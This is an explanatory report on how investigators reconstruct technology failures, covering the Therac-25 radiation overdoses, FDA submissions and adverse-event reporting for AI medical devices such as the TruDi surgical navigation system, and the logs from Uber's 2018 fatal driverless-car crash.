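The Tyler error was a *race*, a fault in which the outcome depends on the timing of processes that run side by side. The Therac-25's software ran several tasks at once, which exchanged information through shared variables. It failed in these steps:

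1. The operator typed "x" and moved the cursor down to the command line. The keyboard task stored the mode and marked data entry as complete.
2. The data-entry routine read the mode, looked up the beam settings for X-rays and began to set the bending magnets, which took about eight seconds.
3. It set the magnets one at a time, with a delay for each. During the delays it was supposed to look for edits, but it did so only while a particular flag was on, and it cleared that flag at the end of the first delay.
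4. Within the eight seconds, the operator moved the cursor up, changed "x" to "e" and returned to the command line. The screen now showed electron mode.
5. A separate task read the new mode and moved the turntable to the electron position.
6. The data-entry routine finished with the magnets, found data entry marked as complete and passed control to the next stage without reading the mode again.

The beam now had the settings for X-rays, and the turntable was in position for electrons. The software did not compare the two. AECL fixed the error by keeping the flag on until all the magnets were ready and by adding a variable to show whether the cursor had left the command line. This explanation comes from AECL's description to the FDA, which Leveson and Turner found incomplete.

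### The counter that returned to zero

The 1987 accident at Yakima had a different cause. The operator moved the turntable to the lamp position to line up the patient, then gave the "set" command to move it back for treatment.

While the machine waited for such commands, the software ran a setup routine several hundred times, adding one to a variable called Class3 on each pass. Another task checked the turntable only if Class3 was not zero. But Class3 was a single byte, which can hold only the numbers from 0 to 255, so adding one to 255 returned it to zero. The software therefore skipped the check on every 256th pass.

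The operator gave the command at exactly that moment. The software detected no fault and turned on the full beam while the turntable was still in the lamp position. AECL corrected this by setting Class3 to a fixed nonzero number on each pass.

AECL's engineers had tested the machine and found it working perfectly. The best clue was a piece of film that the operator had forgotten under the patient. The hospital's physicist exposed new film with the turntable in the lamp position, and the two films appeared to match. AECL then spent a week checking the hardware before it examined the software and found the error.

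### What AECL had on file

In March 1983, AECL had analyzed the machine's safety using a fault tree, a diagram that traces a hazard back to the failures that could cause it. The analysis explicitly excluded any remaining programming errors. AECL assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to "Computer selects wrong energy" and 4 × 10⁻⁹ to "Computer selects wrong mode", without justifying either number. An engineer who trusted this analysis had little reason to suspect the software, and after the Hamilton accident AECL looked for a mechanical cause.

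The manufacturer, AECL, suspected the turntable position switch, although it could not make the switch fail. It redesigned the switch system and announced that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", or 100,000 times. Yet its final incident report to the FDA admitted that it could not be firm about the cause. The physicist at Yakima later wrote that his hospital had not believed its first injured patient had received an overdose because of the announced improvement.

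AECL had little documentation for the software. One programmer had written the code over several years, building on a program begun in 1972 for an older machine, and he left the company in 1986. Lawyers in one lawsuit could not find out what training he had, and the parties settled before he could testify. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the Therac-25 contained routines from the Therac-20. A record of where the code came from might have helped someone find out about the blown fuses in Chicago sooner.

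The test records were no better. The same manager told users that AECL had tested the software for 2,700 hours but, when questioned, said he meant 2,700 hours of use. That figure measures how long the software had been in use, but an investigator would need to know which sequences of commands AECL had tried.

The Therac-25 had no usable audit trail, an event log detailed enough to reconstruct what the machine did. Leveson and Turner point out that without one, nobody could tell whether a sensor had given false information, the software had issued a wrong command, or a moving part had briefly failed. This uncertainty allowed the switch theory to survive for so long. AECL also had no proper system for following up suspected accidents. In February 1986 it told Yakima that there had apparently been no similar injuries, although it had investigated the Hamilton accident and the Marietta patient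 had sued it three months earlier.

A change record might also have helped. AECL's quality control manager testified that the company had found and supposedly fixed a "cursor up" problem twice in 1985, including at the Marietta clinic. Nobody can now determine whether that problem was related to the Tyler accidents.

### The corrective action plan

On 15 April 1986 AECL reported the Tyler accidents to the FDA and sent a letter to its customers. AECL told them to remove the cap of the up-arrow key and tape the contacts underneath, but did not describe the defect or the danger. On 2 May the FDA declared the machine defective and rejected the letter as inadequate. It also demanded a *corrective action plan*, a manufacturer's proposal for removing a defect, subject to the agency's approval.

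| Date | What AECL submitted | How the FDA responded |
|---|---|---|
| 13 June 1986 | First plan, with six items | Asked for software documentation, an analysis of how the changes would affect other functions, and a test plan |
| 26 September | Documents on the software, but no test plan | Asked for a detailed description of the accident and better flow diagrams |
| 12 November | Revision 1, with 12 new software items and a test plan | Asked for clearer error messages and for testing after every software change |
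| 22 December | Revision 2 | After the January accident, asked AECL to halt routine use and add a hardware lock for the turntable |
| 5 March 1987 | Revision 3 | Found "high" and "low" signals reversed in a circuit description |
| 1 May | Revision 4 | Approved it, subject to test results and a safety analysis |
| 21 July | Revision 5, the final plan | Had already given verbal approval |

The plan therefore took five revisions and 13 months, partly because the FDA asked for documents that did not exist. In September 1986 AECL explained that it had no single test plan or report, because it had tested hardware and software "separately and together over many years". When it sent test data in June 1987, an FDA reviewer found that they seemed to "prove the exact opposite result", that edits had no effect on the beam. AECL said a technician had filled in the form incorrectly. In July it told users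 that software documentation for the FDA was still more than a year away.

The FDA was right to refuse a plan it could not assess, but it let hospitals keep using the machine in the meantime. According to an AECL manager, the changes planned after Tyler would have prevented the January accident, but nine months later AECL had not installed them. In November 1985, Canadian regulators had already asked for an independent device to check the turntable, and for dose-rate faults to end treatment instead of pausing it. AECL made neither change at the time, though it could have made both without understanding the software errors. The final plan included both.

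### Would better files have solved the case sooner?

Access to the machine was not enough for Hager and AECL's engineers to find the fault in March 1986. In April they also had the operator's exact memory of her keystrokes, which gave them information an event log would have recorded. She had made the same kind of correction before the March accident, so a log with timed keystrokes might have led Hager to the fault before the second patient was hurt.

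The log would have needed to record the beam settings and the turntable position, because only those would have exposed the mismatch between them. A printout of the screen at Tyler would have shown electron mode, because the screen had accepted the correction, and a dose of 6 units. AECL said the computer did not have enough memory for an audit option, which was a real limit on a machine of that age. The Marietta clinic had no printout of the treatment data because the feature was disabled that day.

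A shared file of incident reports would also have helped, and it required no new technology. If staff at the Yakima hospital had known in January 1986 about the overdoses in Marietta and Hamilton, they would have had good reason to question AECL's assurances. American law then required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries.

Better test files would probably have helped less. Ed Miller, who handled the case at the FDA, thought testing was unlikely to find every error that depends on an operator acting within a very narrow time window. Leveson agrees that standard tests would most likely have missed both known errors. A written specification might have helped more if it had required the software to check the beam against the turntable, because a reviewer could then have noticed that the software lacked this check.

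The source code was not enough by itself either. AECL had it all along, but found the counter error only after the film from Yakima drew attention to the turntable. A consultant who later inspected the code for AECL could not express high confidence in two critical functions, partly because the code was so complex. An outsider with the code but no account of the accident would have faced the same difficulty, and would have needed a machine to test any theory.

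Leveson and Turner could not connect the Marietta, Hamilton and first Yakima accidents to a particular error. Miller thought the Hamilton accident probably had the same cause as the one in 1987. The patient in the first Yakima accident had a striped burn that slotted trays might have explained, but the staff threw the trays away before they realised the burn was abnormal.

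## AI medical devices: the FDA submission, the public summary and the adverse event report

After the Therac-25 accidents, the FDA spent more than a year asking AECL for documents about a machine that hospitals were already using. Today it asks for many of the same documents before a device goes on sale. A company that wants to sell an AI-enabled device in the United States usually files a *510(k) submission* to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The FDA therefore has a detailed file on the device from the start, but the reports it receives after an injury often don't show whether the AI was involved.

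The TruDi Navigation System, a device for sinus surgery, is a good case to follow because two clearances, two recalls and a court opinion about it are public.

### How TruDi works

TruDi helps ear, nose and throat surgeons keep track of an instrument whose tip is inside the patient's head:

1. Staff load a CT or MR scan of the head.
2. They use a probe to record reference points on the patient, and the software lines up the scan with the real head.
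3. An emitter pad produces a weak magnetic field, which induces a current in a sensor at the tip of the instrument.
4. Ten times a second, the software calculates the tip's position and displays it as an icon on the scan. A tracker on the forehead compensates for head movement.

In 2021 Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning. The new software identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the "shortest, valid path" between two points the surgeon chooses.

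Several faults could now mislead a surgeon. If a sensor is badly calibrated, the scan is poorly aligned or the tracker slips, the icon appears in the wrong place. Even when the icon is in the right place, the machine learning could label a structure wrongly or draw a path too close to an artery. To tell these faults apart, an investigator would need the scan, the alignment data, the sensor readings, a record of what the screen displayed and the software version.

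According to *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation republished by Tuoi Tre News, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before Acclarent added AI to its TruDi system. Since then, it has received reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. According to those reports, at least 10 people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Two patients, Erin Ralph and Donna Fernihough, had strokes after operations in June 2022 and May 2023. Both have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to damage to a carotid artery, one of the main arteries to the brain. Acclarent denies this. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports show only that "a TruDi system was in use" when something went wrong.

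The rise in reports is weak evidence against the AI. Nobody has published the number of operations in each period, so the rate of problems is unknown. Another possible cause is that Acclarent had calibrated some TruDi suction instruments incorrectly. It recalled 1,543 of these instruments in November 2021, a month after promoting the new AI features. According to the recall notice, which RegDataLab (2021) reproduces, the error could lead to carotid artery damage.

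### Who may read which document

| Document | What it contains | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) submission | Design, risk analysis and test reports | FDA reviewers; others may request a copy without trade secrets |
| Decision letter and public summary | Intended use, comparison with earlier devices, outline of the tests | Anyone |
| Label | Instructions, warnings and limits | Hospitals and clinicians, and anyone else who obtains the manual |
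| Design and complaint files | Requirements, test records, software changes, complaints and the company's inquiries into them | The company, FDA inspectors, and opponents in a lawsuit if the court allows it |
| Adverse event report | The event, the device and the company's comments | The FDA in full; the public after redaction |
| Recall record | Affected products, the defect and its cause | Anyone |

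The medical software firm Innolitics hosts copies of the FDA's letter and Acclarent's summary for version 2 of TruDi, dated 30 January 2020. The summary compares the device with two older navigation systems. In simulated use, the new version had an average location error of 1.1 mm, compared with 0.63 mm for Acclarent's previous system. Both errors were well within the 2 mm limit. Acclarent tested the device on the bench and on cadavers and submitted no clinical data.

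The FDA cleared version 3 on 21 July 2023, 28 days after receiving the submission. The summary, also available from Innolitics, compares version 3 with version 2. Machine learning was added between the two versions, but the summary never mentions it. The closest entries are manual editing of the *segmentation* (the division of a scan into anatomical parts) and a 3D view of the path to a target, both listed as "software enhancements". The summary gives the average location error in simulated use, now 1.2 mm, but no figure for how accurately the software identifies anatomy.

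A company must file a new submission for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. The company makes that judgement first, and if it considers the change minor, it can record its reasons in its own files and go ahead without a new submission. The public documents do not show whether Acclarent treated the addition of machine learning as a minor change. Ralph's lawyers were still trying to find out in 2024, when Acclarent's lawyer offered them an affidavit naming the AI's supplier and explaining whether the FDA had approved the AI's inclusion.

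Both operations took place before the FDA cleared version 3, so the version 3 summary is of limited use in explaining them. However, it lists "Patient Data Archiving" as "Not supported" in version 2, whereas version 3 can save data to a disk or to the hospital's image archive. An investigator therefore could not count on finding a saved copy of the session, though version 2 may have kept other technical logs.

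The most specific public document is FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023). It concerns a curette (a scraping instrument) that the FDA (2020) had cleared separately from the navigation system. Two builds of software version 2.3.1 displayed the curette's tip in the wrong place on the screen. The recall notice told hospitals to stop using the curette with the navigation system until they had installed version 2.3.2. The FDA lists the cause as "Software Design Change", which narrows the possible causes considerably but does not identify the change or explain why the company's tests missed it.

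### What the FDA asks for and what clinicians get

TruDi's summaries are fairly typical. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined the public summaries of 691 devices. Of these, 71.8% included no results from a safety assessment and 91.3% included none from a bias assessment. Only 42 mentioned potential risks to health.

In January 2025, the FDA proposed improvements to both the submissions and the public documents in a 67-page draft guidance. The draft covers the whole life of a device, from development to use (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). It is still not final, but the agency made it one of its top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Even the final version will be a recommendation,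 since guidance of this kind creates no legal duties.

Greenberg Traurig's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on AI-Enabled Medical Devices* summarises the proposal. The submission should include a device description, validation of performance and a plan for managing risks. The label should explain in clear language how the AI works, its limits and how to use it. The draft also includes a sample model card that companies can adapt for the label. The sample has places for the version, intended use, performance, limits and risks, and it resembles the card that Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2018.

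The table compares the two. The entries on version history and unresolved faults come from the FDA's 2023 guidance on device software, which also applies to devices with AI.

| Subject | Submission to the FDA | Label, including the model card | What the label leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and operation | Inputs, outputs, users, degree of automation, settings that users can change | The same in simpler language | Very little |
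| Risks | Each hazard, its possible causes and the measures against it | Warnings and known limits | The analysis behind the warnings |
| Data | Sources, exclusions, how experts labelled the data, separation of training and test data | Size, origin and patient groups in outline | Exclusions and labelling methods |
| Model | Architecture, training method, thresholds, checks on the quality of inputs | Type of model in general terms | Reasons for the thresholds; details of training |
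| Performance tests | Protocols, pass marks and full results, including results by patient group | Main results, with some breakdown by group | Protocols and pass marks |
| Tests with users | What users misunderstood and how the company responded | Instructions that came out of the tests | The misunderstandings themselves |
| Monitoring after sale | How the company will detect a decline in performance, and what it will do | A short description | The level of decline that triggers action |
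| Software | Version history and unresolved faults | The current version | Earlier versions and most known faults |

An investigator needs the information in the last column, most of which a surgeon deciding whether to use a device can do without. If a model misses a tumour in an unusually dark image, the label might include a warning about poor image quality. The submission could show that the company had a check for dark images and what threshold it used. An investigator could then run the image through the check to see whether the check should have rejected it.

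A label can warn about a type of error without helping investigators tell whether that error caused a particular incident. Medtronic makes heart monitors that use AI to reduce false alarms, and its product literature acknowledges that the AI can misclassify real abnormal rhythms. The FDA received at least 16 reports of missed rhythms or pauses. Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 episodes and found that the device had missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the others to the way data appeared on screen. It declined to explain fully what went wrong in each case, so outsiders cannot check its conclusion.

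The company writes the submission and the label before the harm occurs, so neither contains anything about a particular patient. They establish how the device should behave. Someone else has to record what the device actually did.

### Change control plans

AI developers often want to retrain a model on new data after it goes on sale, and a new submission for every update would be slow. Since December 2022, American law has let them agree on future changes with the FDA in advance, in a *predetermined change control plan*. According to the law firm Knobbe Martens, the plan sets out which modifications a company will make and how it will assess them. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current final guidance.

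A plan has three parts. The first describes each planned modification. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each modification and of all the modifications together.

Suppose a company sells software that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. The company's plan allows it to retrain the model once a year on images from more hospitals. The new version must find at least 92% of the collapsed lungs in images that the developers have never used for training, and its results may not fall by more than two percentage points for any age group. If the new version passes both tests, the company can release it without asking the FDA again. A version that scores 94% overall but drops by five points for patients over 80 fails the second test, so the company can't release it under the plan.

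The plan describes in advance the changes the company has permission to make, so an investigator can judge an update against it. It does not show which updates the company made, when each hospital installed them or whether the test results were genuine. Those facts are in the company's own change record, so an outsider who has only the plan cannot learn them.

The FDA's public database records whether the agency authorised a plan for a device. It did not authorise one for TruDi, according to *K231862 TruDi® Navigation System V3 (FG-2000-00)* (2023), an entry in an unofficial copy of the database. Updates are common with or without such a plan. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis of AI radiology devices in which 44.9% had changed software version since the FDA authorised them.

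### The company's own files

The manufacturer keeps the fullest record of a device. American law requires it to keep a design file with the requirements engineers set, the tests they ran and the changes they made. The company must also log every complaint, decide whether to investigate it and record what it found. FDA inspectors may enter a factory at reasonable times and copy the required records.

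FDA inspectors long had no routine access to some of device makers' most candid records. Under the old quality system rule, companies could withhold their reports of internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews. An inspector could ask an executive to certify in writing that the audits had taken place, but could not ask to read them. The new Quality Management System Regulation, which took effect on 2 February 2026, adopts the international standard ISO 13485 and drops the exception, so inspectors may now read all three kinds of report.

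Companies had objected that auditors would be less frank if a regulator might read their work. The concern is reasonable, because a private audit that identifies faults is better than one that regulators can read but that plays faults down. But the FDA answered that companies already show such records to other regulators and outside auditors. The change could be particularly useful for AI, because device makers often obtain it from another firm, and an audit of that supplier might show what the device maker knew about the model's training and tests.

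An inspector also has to find the right company. Acclarent says in the lawsuits that it distributed TruDi but did not design or make it. The 2020 summary supports this, listing Biosense Webster (Israel) as the manufacturer and Acclarent as the distributor. The 2023 recall record lists Acclarent under "Recalling Firm/Manufacturer".

Injured patients have no right to inspect these files. Ralph tried to obtain some of them before deciding whom to sue. She wanted to know whether the surgeon, Marc Dean, had made a mistake, whether the specialist monitoring her nerves had failed to pass on a warning, or whether the navigation system was defective, particularly because of its AI. She already had an affidavit from Dean and had questioned the monitoring company. Her lawyer told the court that Dean's records showed he did not know he was near the carotid artery, and that the monitoring had seemed to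 work properly.

A trial judge in Texas ordered Acclarent to answer questions and hand over documents. On 7 June 2024, an appeals court reversed the order. Justice Walker (2024), in *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*, explained that questioning a company before a lawsuit is exceptional, and that Ralph had not shown why its benefit outweighed the burden on Acclarent. Yeary (2024), a lawyer who blogs about drug and device cases, agreed and called such early disclosure "invasive".

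The ruling protects companies from people who demand documents in the hope of finding a reason to sue. It also left Ralph two weeks to file her claim, and she had to accuse the company before looking for the evidence. She did sue, but a protective order now prevents the public from reading much of the evidence.

The design file will probably matter in both cases. Fernihough alleges that Acclarent set a goal of "only 80% accuracy" for some of the new technology, and that Dean, a paid consultant to the company, had warned of unresolved problems. Reuters could not establish whether Dean gave that warning. The engineers' requirements should contain the accuracy target, and test reports should show the accuracy the software achieved, but neither number is in the public summaries.

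### Reports after a harm

The rules on reporting are in Part 803 of the FDA's regulations. Hospitals must now report, which they did not have to do at the time of the Therac-25 accidents.

| Who reports | What they report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it happened again | FDA | 30 days |
| Manufacturer | An event that requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public | FDA | 5 working days |
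| Hospital, nursing home or outpatient clinic | A death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital, nursing home or outpatient clinic | A serious injury | Manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |
| Importer | A death or serious injury | FDA and manufacturer | 30 days |
| Importer | A malfunction | Manufacturer | 30 days |

Individual doctors and patients may report but don't have to, and a doctor's private office doesn't count as a hospital under the rule. The reporting deadline is counted from when the company or hospital learns of the event. Fernihough alleges that an Acclarent representative was watching the operation. If she is right, Acclarent would have learned of the event immediately.

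The adverse event report form has spaces for the patient's age and sex, the date and type of event, and the device's brand, model, serial number and lot number. The reporter describes what happened, and the manufacturer adds codes and comments about its evaluation. The manufacturer must include whatever it can reasonably find out by contacting the hospital or testing the device, and must send a further report if it learns more. A report is not an admission that the device caused the harm.

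The FDA publishes these reports, without names or trade secrets, in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* lists the main contents of a public entry as the names of the device and manufacturer, dates, a type of event ("Malfunction", "Injury", "Death" or "Other") and two short narratives.

### What researchers found in MAUDE

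Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, tested whether adverse event reports could support a safety programme for AI. They reviewed 429 reports about devices with AI and judged from the narratives whether the AI might have contributed to the event. It might have in 108 reports (25.2%), and another 148 (34.5%) contained too little information to tell.

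In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) took a larger sample and examined the form's fields as well as the narratives. They matched 823 devices with 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 and compared the gaps in these reports with those in reports about medical devices in general.

| Missing information | Devices with AI | Devices in general |
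|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The comparison probably overstates the effect of AI. By the paper's counts, 594 of the 943 reports involve two product types, a machine that identifies microbes in patient samples and a home blood glucose meter. Home users have no hospital safety office to fill in a form for them. The meter's maker, DarioHealth, wrote in one report that a customer had refused to help it troubleshoot, and in another that a customer had not responded to its messages.

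Counting reports by event type can also be misleading, because a report of a death or injury doesn't mean that the device caused it. Babic and colleagues found two reports of deaths, both involving the glucose meter, and neither narrative gave any reason to think that the meter was responsible. In another case, the company HeartFlow analysed a patient's heart scan and gave a negative result that later proved wrong. The patient had developed serious chest pain and needed an urgent procedure. HeartFlow reported an injury, then found that one of its analysts had made the mistake and that the software had worked properly.

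Ignoring rare reports would also be wrong. Babic and colleagues found only two reports for a system that lets hospital staff watch patients' heart monitors remotely. In both, the system had failed to send an emergency alert to the right people. Nobody was seriously harmed, but the same failure could seriously harm another patient.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices from authorisation until August 2024 or an earlier recall. They searched MAUDE and safety notices from 18 European countries for reports about these devices. Companies had recalled 43 of the devices, and 22 of those had no matching report or notice. The search may have missed some reports because it relied on device names, and companies can find a fault before it hurts anyone. Even so, an outsider watching both sources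 would have had no warning for about half of the recalled devices.

Companies had recalled nine of the 18 devices that had at least one report coded "insufficient information". Ren and colleagues estimated that devices with such a report had roughly three times the risk of recall at any given time as devices without one, but with so few devices, the plausible range ran from a slightly lower risk to almost 13 times the risk. So a vague report is no reason to assume that a device is safe.

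Recall counts depend heavily on how researchers match records. Another study, which MedTech Dive covered in August 2025, linked 60 of 950 devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of those recalls happened within a year of authorisation.

The number of devices has grown since these studies collected their data. By early 2026 the FDA had authorised at least 1,357 devices with AI, twice as many as at the end of 2022. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list, and at least 115 of the reports mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The FDA's capacity to read these reports has shrunk. Current and former staff told Reuters that a unit of about 40 AI scientists had lost 15 since early 2025. The health department replied that the agency was still recruiting and applied the same rigorous standards to devices with AI as to any other product.

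The FDA acknowledges that its list is incomplete, so relevant devices may be missing. TruDi's code does not appear in the breakdown by product code that Babic and colleagues published, although their data run to 2023. This may be because researchers can't easily recognise a device as AI-enabled if its public summary never mentions machine learning. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* describes a similar difficulty, in which researchers had to screen records by hand because the standard names for devices include no codes for AI.

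### Why the reports contain so little

The submission and the injury report are about the same device, but different people write them for different purposes. A reviewer reading the submission wants to know whether the device is good enough to sell, and can question the engineers. The person who first reports an injury may be a nurse or a patient who has never seen the submission and doesn't know which details would matter to the people who wrote it.

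The adverse event report form has no separate field for the software version, although that is often the first thing an engineer would ask about. A reporter can put the version in the narrative, and for some software the lot number or device identifier includes it. The form also has no place for the input, such as the scan the model analysed, or for the model's exact output. Without them, nobody can replay the case. An investigator reading that TruDi displayed "the wrong location" in 2023 could not tell whether the hospital had one of the two faulty builds.

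Clinicians often can't see the fault. TruDi's icon looks the same whether its position is right or wrong, so a surgeon discovers an error only when something bleeds. Sometimes the software is just one of several plausible causes. Surgeons may never suspect it because they believe the mistake was theirs, or may blame it too quickly because they are worried about a lawsuit.

Some failures can't be detected from a single case. Babic and colleagues imagine a model that gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease. The model is doing well if 80 of them have it and is badly wrong if only 30 do. But no individual doctor can tell that it is wrong, because any one healthy patient could be among the 20% expected not to have the disease. Individual doctors also can't tell when a model slowly gets worse as the patients change. A system that collects one event at a time will miss both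 problems unless someone compares predictions with outcomes across many patients.

People also fail to report problems. If a triage tool gives poor advice, busy doctors may stop looking at it without filing a complaint, which leaves the manufacturer with nothing to pass on. The FDA also lets manufacturers of many devices report certain malfunctions in grouped summaries, so some malfunctions appear only as part of a total. In Ren and colleagues' sample, 552 of the 903 devices were eligible for summary reporting.

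Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers send an update every three months if they have significantly changed the training data or the conditions of use, and check for differences in results between similar patients. These measures would help with gradual decline in performance and with unfair results. They would be less useful to someone in Ralph's position, who needs the record of one operation.

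### Burden and trade secrets

The FDA cautions that MAUDE reports often lack detail, omit trade secrets and can't establish blame on their own, and that several may describe the same event. Manufacturers also caution against reading too much into reports about their products. A June 2025 report alleged that Sonio Detect, a program for prenatal ultrasound, labelled fetal structures as the wrong body parts. Its owner, Samsung Medison, answered that the report "does not indicate any safety issue". The report mentions no injured patient, but without the images an outsider can't judge whether the complaint was justified.

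The FDA estimates that the information in a 510(k) submission already takes 79 hours on average to prepare, and quarterly updates would add to that for every device that changes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, warned in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that badly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. It was replying to an FDA discussion paper (2026) on devices that use generative AI, which also asked for views on monitoring after sale. The Chamber supported the FDA's idea of judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. This would put the heaviest duties on devices that could do the most damage.

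Babic and colleagues also have some sympathy for manufacturers, because the current system requires them to file malfunction reports of limited value. Improving the reports would not always require filing more of them.

The objection that reporting is a burden is much weaker for a software version field. The manufacturer knows which versions it has released and can usually find out which one a hospital was running. The version is hardly a trade secret either, since the FDA identified both of TruDi's faulty builds in the recall record. The model's design and training data are more sensitive, but inspectors can already read files on them without making them public.

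The patient's scan is more a privacy concern than a commercial one. The hospital could keep it with the device's output and release both only to the FDA, the manufacturer or the patient. For TruDi, that would have required the device to save the session. Acclarent added archiving in version 3, and according to its summary, the FDA does not regulate that function.

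## Two driverless car crashes: Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023

An operation with the TruDi system may leave no saved copy of what the surgeon saw on the screen. Driverless cars usually leave much fuller records, because engineers need detailed event logs to improve the *automated driving system*, the sensors and software that steer, accelerate and brake. In two crashes, one in Arizona and one in California, a car with such a system hit a woman on foot and recorded most of what it detected and did. A federal agency published an explanation of the Arizona crash that traced its causes as far as Uber's management. Cruise left the worst part of the California crash out of its report to the regulator.

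### The last 5.6 seconds in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a main road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system, and it had been driving itself for 19 minutes. An Uber employee, the *operator*, sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

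The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates aircraft accidents and selected road crashes in the United States. Its report on the Uber crash, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), uses the car's log to list what the system detected. Radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. The later classifications came from *lidar*, which measures distances with laser light.

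| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification of the woman | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
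| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path, too late to steer around; system holds back braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Still in the car's path; system sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator takes the wheel |

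The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software predicted where an object would go by combining the object's earlier positions with a *goal*, meaning what that type of object typically does. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. It gave unknown objects no goal and treated them as stationary. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lane. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk also had no goal. The software could detect from their movement that they were crossing if it kept classifying them as pedestrians, but it never classified this woman as a pedestrian.

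Keeping her earlier positions might not have been enough alone. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the classification had stayed the same just long enough for the software to use some history, and it still predicted that she would travel along the lane. Uber later changed the software to keep the history when a classification changes and to include crossing in the middle of a block among the goals it can assign to a pedestrian.

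### Two sets of brakes that did not work

Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. They therefore designed this procedure for emergencies:

1. The software declared an emergency if avoiding a collision required a deceleration of more than 7 metres per second squared, or required braking to build up faster than 5 metres per second cubed.
2. It then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator.
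3. If braking within those two limits could still prevent the collision after that second, the car braked.
4. If not, the car sounded an alert and slowed gradually. It did not brake hard just to soften the impact.

The log's figures allow a rough check of how much the one-second delay mattered. When the emergency began, the car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second and was about 22 metres from the woman. Stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, so at 7 metres per second squared the car needed about 27 metres and could not have stopped in time within Uber's limits, even without the delay. Braking also had to build up slowly and would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach full force, longer than the time left. If only the delay had been removed, the car would probably still have hit her at more than 30 mph. The limits on braking and the failure to predict her path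 therefore mattered at least as much as the delay.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians, but Uber had it switch off whenever the experimental system was driving. Both companies said the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brakes were not designed to prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its system switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. These simulations assumed that Volvo's sensors worked perfectly. However, physical tests by Thatcham Research, a British testing centre, supported the result. When Thatcham drove the same model at a dummy with a bicycle, the car either missed the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it.

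Uber did something close to a replay by simulating the scene with its software from September 2018. The new version identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. This is good evidence that the software was a root cause, although Uber ran the simulation itself and had an interest in showing it had fixed the problem.

### Which record supported which finding

To explain the Uber crash, NTSB investigators had to combine the car's driving log with records from other companies, the police and Uber's managers. The log showed why the car did not brake but contained nothing about what the operator was watching.

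| Finding | Record or test |
|---|---|
| The software never identified a pedestrian | Driving log, which Uber played back for investigators |
| The operator was looking down for most of the last six seconds | Camera facing the driver's seat |
| Her phone was streaming a television show | Streaming companies' records, which the police obtained |
| She was not using the car's tablet, as she had said she was | Tablet log |
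| An attentive driver could have seen the woman | Tests at the site at night, and an analysis of the line of sight |
| Uber rarely checked on its operators | Company records and interviews |

The operator told investigators that she had been using the tablet as part of her job, but the tablet's log was inconsistent with her account. From the footage alone, investigators could have told only that she was looking towards the centre of the car, where both the tablet and her phone were.

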